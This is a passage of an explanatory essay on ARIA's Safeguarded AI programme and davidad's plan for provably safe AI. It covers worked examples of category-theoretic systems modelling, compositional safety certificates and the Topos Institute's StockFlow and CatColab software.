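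By August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of the theory projects as active and seven as closed. Three of the seven were among the 11 categorical projects, so the closures were not concentrated in category theory.

Cybersecurity is an urgent problem but a poor test of the bet on category theory, because programmers already write software in formal languages and conventional tools can prove things about it. Ammann's main precedent is a defence research programme that used the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system. The programme's verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. The seL4 team used an ordinary proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs, and did not need category theory. Davidad suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration for Safeguarded AI. Engineers would learn less from a working firewall about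 whether the categorical language helps than from seeing someone join a grid model to an epidemic model.

### Can anyone write the model?

If a clogged drain removes a quarter of the water each minute instead of half, the water level in the example rises from 40 centimetres to 50, then 57.5, then 63, and the tank overflows in the third minute. The proof is still correct for a tank that drains by half each minute, but it doesn't apply to the clogged one.

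Davidad's sets of distributions are a partial remedy. The engineer can allow for every drain rate from a quarter to a half. The controller that adds 20 centimetres then fails the check, but one that adds 15 passes, because a tank at or below 60 stays there even with the slowest drain. A wider range makes the proof more trustworthy and the controller more cautious, but it covers a clogged drain only if someone thinks to include that case.

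Davidad had once made this objection himself, criticising the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposals for provably beneficial AI on the grounds that the map is not the territory. By 2022 he thought that good enough maps were possible. A commenter on his post pointed out that a system capable of finding the right policy would put adversarial pressure on the theorem, making even small gaps between the model and the world dangerous. Another suspected that the real danger was in the modelling stage, where an AI system would have to understand things that people don't. Davidad replied that the modelling would mostly consolidate known science, and that superhuman ingenuity was needed for engineering, where every design would have to pass the check.

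Nathan Labenz raised the problem again in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview with davidad on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz didn't trust the world models either, so he felt he was just moving his uncertainty from one place to another. Davidad answered that people wrongly picture such a model as a simulator. Nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but someone might still prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent. Likewise, one can use the total energy in a system to put an upper limit on the probability of an event without tracing everything the system does. He also argued that the best scientific theories are short, and that known physics already covers far more than critical infrastructure requires. He thought many thousands of scientists could audit the whole model with help from AI.

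This is a good answer to the worry that the world is too chaotic to predict, but a less convincing one to the worry about omissions, because a bound on hurricanes is only as reliable as the climate science it starts from. The approach is therefore most credible where scientists already agree. In the 2024 thesis, davidad limited early applications to systems with a solid scientific consensus, good measurements and little sensitivity to initial conditions. Ammann is cautious about subjects such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, where researchers may have to settle for showing that a model is consistent, without showing that it is correct.

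Harm is even harder to model than water levels. One objection to the 2022 plan was that people struggle to evaluate formal statements even a few hundred lines long, so they might as well rely on informal judgement. Davidad answered that informal judgement is inconsistent and that laws have done a lot of good by drawing definite lines. He also said that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value, as long as it limits the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones. That is more achievable, but it leaves many decisions to whoever writes the specification. A formal language can ensure that "injured" means the same thing throughout a model, but the writer still has to decide whether a panic attack counts as an injury.

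As AI systems take over the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme includes separate work on how the people affected should choose them. Ammann also acknowledges that the benefit of using AI for this work still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are. Category theory doesn't directly help with any of this. The skeptics' objection that language is not the bottleneck seems right for a model of a single tank or grid. For a model that spans several sciences, combining the parts is one of the difficulties.

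### Too late for the original plan

In the 2026 interview, davidad recalled estimating in 2022 that the Open Agency Architecture would take 5 to 10 years. Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, had told him it would take 30 to 60. Davidad said that even his own estimate, 2027 to 2032, now seemed too late, because the method would already have to be ready to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

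The plan had also assumed that governments would require everyone with enough computing power to use AI in this way or an equally safe way. Davidad no longer thinks they will, partly because China is trying to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment. He now hopes that well-behaved AI systems will use the tools to prove things to each other and defend against dangerous ones.

He said the mathematics itself was on schedule, and some useful tools were expected at the end of 2027. A theory document of several hundred pages by Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci and others was due in September 2026. Programmers had also begun work on Kolm, a database that checks proofs while large numbers of AI systems build them together. Kolm was on GitHub at a very early stage, and the plan was for it to exchange proofs with Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Ammann names category theory as one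 of five fields behind this kind of infrastructure, along with distributed databases, version control, proof assistants and compilers. There was still nothing for world modelling that anyone could try.

Most of these setbacks would have happened with any mathematical language. General AI progress removed the reason for the machine-learning track, and international politics ended davidad's hopes for an agreement. But the slow start counts against the categorical approach, at least as a choice for an urgent problem. Two years after the programme began, its work on world modelling was almost entirely theoretical, and by Baez's account the programme had given up on integrating all the teams' formalisms. A simpler design based on existing modelling languages, like the small version in the 2023 roadmap, might have given engineers something to use much sooner, though probably for only one kind of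 system at a time.

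## Combining models and safety proofs: the work of the Topos Institute and its collaborators

A general modelling language is worth the effort mainly when a model needs more than one kind of mathematics. Davidad and Lynch (2023) described this problem in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, a post on the Topos Institute's blog. A model of a hydraulic machine needs rigid-body physics for the pistons and fluid physics for the oil. A model of a power grid has to include continuously varying voltages, switches that are either on or off, and partly random weather. Engineers have good mathematics for each of these, but they often join the pieces with custom code. Davidad and Lynch complained that it is hard to trust the predictions of a model that consists of more than 100,000 lines of loosely specified Python.

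They wanted to give even the messiest model an exact mathematical meaning, so that people could compare faster approximations with it. They didn't promise to solve the equations any better than mathematical physicists, who have worked on such problems for generations. They thought the work could occupy a large community for decades, with some benefits along the way, and they called category theory the only tradition mature and broad enough for the job. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) complains more specifically that existing languages for modelling machines, such as Modelica, can't adequately express probabilistic models, let alone proofs about neural controllers. That is a reason to want a new language, but not necessarily one based on category theory.

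### Tanks, pipes and lenses

The most developed answer is David Jaz Myers's theory of systems, which Safeguarded AI kept when it narrowed its plans in 2025. Because people disagree about what a system is, *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) lets users choose what counts as a system, how it connects to others and what it means for one system to simplify another. If their choices satisfy certain conditions, the general theorems apply.

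One common choice is the Moore machine. It has sets $S$ of states, $A$ of inputs and $O$ of outputs, with an update function $u : S \times A \to S$ and a view function $v : S \to O$. For example, a tank might lose half its water at every step and then receive an inflow $a$. Its state and output are both the level $x$, and its update is $u(x, a) = 0.5x + a$. Some of the lost water runs into a second tank, whose level $y$ updates to $0.5y + 0.2x$.

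A lens is also a pair of functions. It connects an inner interface, with outputs $O_1$ and inputs $A_1$, to an outer one:

$$w : O_1 \to O_2, \qquad w^\sharp : O_1 \times A_2 \to A_1.$$

The function $w$ carries observations outward, and $w^\sharp$ carries inputs inward. The plumbing between the tanks is a lens. Going outward, it sends the two levels $(x, y)$ to $y$, if $y$ is all that an outsider can see. Going inward, it takes the levels and the outside inflow $a$ and returns $(a, x)$, so the first tank receives $a$ and the second receives $x$. A Moore machine is a lens too: the view carries the state outward, and the update uses the incoming input to produce the next state. Composing the lenses wires the tanks together into a single machine with the update

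$$(x, y) \mapsto (0.5x + a,\; 0.5y + 0.2x).$$

Lenses make the plumbing a mathematical object of the same kind as the tanks, so one can prove things about the plumbing separately, although that formula can be written without them.

Modellers also need to relate one model to another, for example when they replace a detailed model with a simpler one. Libkind and Myers point out that the two standard categorical approaches to systems left out maps between systems. They use a double category, in which one kind of arrow wires systems together and another kind maps one system to another. Squares between these arrows record when the wiring and the maps are compatible. If every component has a simplification, and the simplifications are consistent about what travels along the wires, then wiring up the simplified components gives a simplification of the whole system.

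### Certificates that combine

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, added safety proofs to this theory with funding from ARIA. Let $\varphi(s)$ mean that the state $s$ is safe, $\alpha(a)$ that the input $a$ meets the machine's assumption, and $\gamma(o)$ that the output $o$ meets its guarantee. A machine is certified if, for every state and input,

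$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(a) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s, a)), \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s)).$$

When a machine is in a safe state, its output meets the guarantee, and any acceptable input takes it to another safe state. A machine that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe as long as its inputs are acceptable.

Suppose the first tank is safe at levels from 0 to 10. If $a$ is between 0 and 5, the next level is at most $0.5 \times 10 + 5 = 10$, so the tank is certified and can guarantee an output from 0 to 10. Suppose the second tank is safe from 0 to 4, and assume that $x$ is between 0 and 10. Its next level is at most $2 + 2 = 4$, so it is certified too.

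The wiring needs its own certificate, which shows that the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about outside inputs, imply each component's assumption. It must also show that the components' guarantees imply the guarantee of the whole. Capucci and Myers prove that certified components joined by certified wiring make a certified system. For the two tanks, this is easy to check, because the first tank guarantees exactly the range that the second one assumes. Both tanks therefore stay safe forever, and nobody has to examine combinations of $x$ and $y$. That saves little work with two tanks, but fifty tanks with a hundred possible levels each would have $100^{50}$ combinations.

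If the inflow rises to 6, the first tank's level can be guaranteed only to stay at or below 12, since $0.5 \times 12 + 6 = 12$. The second tank's proof still assumes that level is at most 10, so the combined proof fails at the connection between the tanks. The danger is real in this case: when $x$ is 12, a level of 4 in the second tank rises to 4.4 in one step, and it approaches 4.8 if $x$ stays at 12. An engineer can see which connection caused the failure and either limit the inflow or install a bigger second tank.

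A system can be safe even if the proof fails. If the inflow alternates between 6 and 0 and both tanks start empty, the first tank never rises above 8 and the second is safe. The proof still fails because the assumption limits the size of each inflow but doesn't include the alternation. Capucci and Myers hope to extend their method to specifications about a system's whole history.

The wires can also form a loop. Suppose the inflow to the first tank is 1 plus the level of the second. Each tank's safety then depends on the other's, but the proof avoids circularity because a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state. If both tanks are safe at one step, both outputs are in range, so both inputs are acceptable and both tanks will be safe at the next step.

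Capucci and Myers also prove a rule for carrying a certificate from a simplified model back to a detailed one. Suppose the first tank is really two tanks with levels $p$ and $q$, each of which loses half its water at every step, and all the inflow goes into $p$. The total $p + q$ then behaves exactly like $x$, so the certificate for $x$ proves that the total stays between 0 and 10. If one tank lost half its water and the other only a third, the certificate wouldn't carry over unless an engineer counted the difference as extra inflow and allowed for it in the assumption.

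### Random systems and differential equations

The framework also covers machines whose next state is uncertain, once someone has defined what it means for an uncertain state to be safe. Capucci and Myers most want to develop the example of partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts on incomplete information. Safeguarded AI needs to handle probabilities, but this part of the theory is less finished. Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, addresses a problem with how Myers's earlier theory handled the histories of these uncertain systems. Wang's version records how a system's states at different times depend on each other, as well as the probabilities at each moment. Wang calls the use of such modelling for safer AI "still hypothetical at this stage".

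For systems of differential equations, Capucci and Myers replace the set of safe states with a Lyapunov function. This is a function $\varphi$ that is zero at a resting point and positive elsewhere, and engineers use it rather like a measure of energy. If it keeps falling, the system settles down. When there are outside inputs, the condition becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\varphi(x) \le \alpha(a) - \kappa(\varphi(x)),$$

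where $\alpha(a)$ limits how hard the input can push $\varphi$ up, and $\kappa(\varphi(x))$ is a downward pull that grows with $\varphi$. For example, if $dx/dt = -x + a$ and $\varphi(x) = x^2$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}x^2 = -2x^2 + 2xa \le a^2 - x^2.$$

If $a$ stays between $-3$ and $3$, then $x^2$ falls whenever $x$ is outside that range. This shows, without solving the equation, that $x$ returns to the range or gets arbitrarily close to it.

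Combining these certificates takes more care. Let $x$ drive a second system, $dy/dt = -y + 2x$. The same kind of calculation shows that $y^2$ grows at a rate of at most $4x^2 - y^2$. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) \le a^2 + 3x^2 - y^2.$$

The first system's pull of $x^2$ is too small to offset the push of $4x^2$, so the proof fails even though the pair is stable. Using $y^2/8$ instead of $y^2$ fixes this, because the push is then only $x^2/2$ and half of the pull remains. Capucci and Myers use the term "slack" for the amount of pull that a connection uses up, and whoever combines the certificates has to check that enough is left. Slack doesn't fit into their general construction, so they had to build the version for differential equations separately.

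### An old method in a new setting

Amir Pnueli introduced assume-guarantee reasoning in 1985, and computer scientists have since written programs that find suitable assumptions automatically. An engineer could have used those methods to reach the same conclusions about the two tanks. Control theorists already knew that stable systems of this kind can be connected in sequence. Capucci and Myers use that example to illustrate slack. Their paper is about the algebra, and they leave practical implementations to future work.

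They mainly add generality. They noticed that the two conditions for a certificate have almost the same form as the two functions of a Moore machine. A certified machine is a Moore machine in a different category, where each object is a set with some elements marked, such as the levels from 0 to 10 among all possible levels. The rule for combining certificates is then composition of lenses in that category. For a new kind of system, a mathematician can check a short list of conditions and get both proof rules, instead of proving them from scratch. Capucci and Myers also describe their formulation of assume-guarantee reasoning for Lyapunov functions as novel.

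In 2023 Capucci proposed that new work should say something new that interests speakers of the old language, a test his paper with Myers only partly passes. Treating software verification and the stability of differential equations so similarly is new, but the paper doesn't verify any system that specialists couldn't already verify. The generality would be most useful to someone writing a single checker for many kinds of model, which is a goal of Safeguarded AI. Even there, differential equations have so far needed special treatment.

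### Who uses the software

Topos and its collaborators have achieved more in ordinary modelling, where they have written software for years. Epidemiologists often draw stock-and-flow diagrams, with boxes for groups such as susceptible and infected people and arrows for movement between them. Nathaniel Osgood, a computer scientist at the University of Saskatchewan, worked on Canada's pandemic response and was frustrated that existing software didn't let experts from different fields combine their knowledge. With Baez, Sophie Libkind and others, he developed StockFlow, which Topos Institute's *Categories for Epidemiology* (2023) introduced to a wider audience. Specialists can use it to model different aspects of an outbreak separately and then join the models.

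Although StockFlow began with a modeller's problem, Wolchover reports that it has yet to spread among epidemiologists. Osgood does teach it to his students, and Tom Leinster told Wolchover that it was "genuinely something that could be used". Applied category theorists have made even less headway in climate science, which Baez had hoped to help since 2011. They argue that more rigour would make climate models stronger and better at taking in new information. Capucci told her it was "a bit true" that applied category theorists are underdogs whom nobody likes.

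Topos caused some of the difficulty itself. StockFlow belongs to AlgebraicJulia, a family of programming libraries, and Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) acknowledges that most of these require users to learn a fair amount of category theory. This put off many potential users and most of the people who might have written easier-to-use programs for them. Topos responded with CatColab, a web application in which people build models by filling in forms, without having to know the mathematics.

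CatColab's abstract approach lets it use the same code for diagrams from different fields. Biologists draw networks of genes that promote or inhibit each other, and social scientists draw causal loop diagrams of factors that raise or lower each other, but the two are mathematically identical. Users can also build models out of other models. In the version described in Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026), they can import the standard model of susceptible, infected and recovered people and add a vaccinated group to it. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) reports that this now works for stock-and-flow diagrams too, so users can now combine any model in CatColab with others of its type.

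The best-documented users are close to the project. In July 2025, people in Saskatoon who had experienced homelessness spent a day drawing causal loop diagrams of what drives it. Osgood (2025), whose lab helped run the event, planned to use CatColab to find feedback loops in the diagrams and called it arguably the most important tool for the next stage. The use is worthwhile, but finding loops in a diagram is a standard computing task that doesn't need category theory.

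After a workshop with disease modellers in January 2026, Tim Hosgood of the Topos Institute rebuilt a published model of the immune response to a respiratory virus (*Why build a categorical model?*, 2026). The original consisted of six equations, a table of parameters and an informal diagram. To draw the model as a formal diagram, he had to make choices that the equations leave open. For example, infected cells die, produce virus and produce interferon, a protein that helps fight the infection. These could be three separate processes or parts of a single one, and the equations are the same either way. The formal diagram gives modellers something specific to disagree with, although a careful colleague might have asked the same question without it. Hosgood called the exercise useful but complex, and two parts of his final diagram were still marked as unresolved. He also often made mistakes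 when turning diagrams into equations by hand, which CatColab now does automatically.

CatColab can check a safety specification only in a narrow sense. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced a check for Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. A user can ask whether the tokens can ever reach a given arrangement, such as one representing two trains on the same stretch of track. This is a real safety check, but specialised programs already do it, and it doesn't use Capucci and Myers's method. The release announcements up to version 0.6, the latest as of November 2026, mention no way to attach assumptions, guarantees or certificates to components.

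For physical systems, CatColab doesn't yet offer even the basic protection of type checking. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) describes connecting it to a program that simulates things like heat and flowing water. The first attempt, in 2024, ran into gaps in CatColab's mathematical theory, which couldn't yet handle operations with several inputs in this setting. By July 2026 the connection worked, but the theory was still incomplete, so CatColab "just holds the data" that describes the simulation, without checking it. A conventional programmer could have written a rough checker and improved it later, but Topos wants the mathematics to be right first, which delays the software.

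AI may make such tools easier to learn and use. Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame*, an essay about CatColab, which ARIA's programme supports, argues that language models have made formal models easy to write and strict languages more valuable, because a strict language catches the AI's mistakes. In the essay's main example, a language model proposes rules that a database of American airline tickets should obey, and a type checker tests them against the data and finds that many, but not all, hold. But AI also helps the conventional alternatives, because the same systems can write the custom code that joins two ordinary models and help prove things about that code in an established proof assistant.
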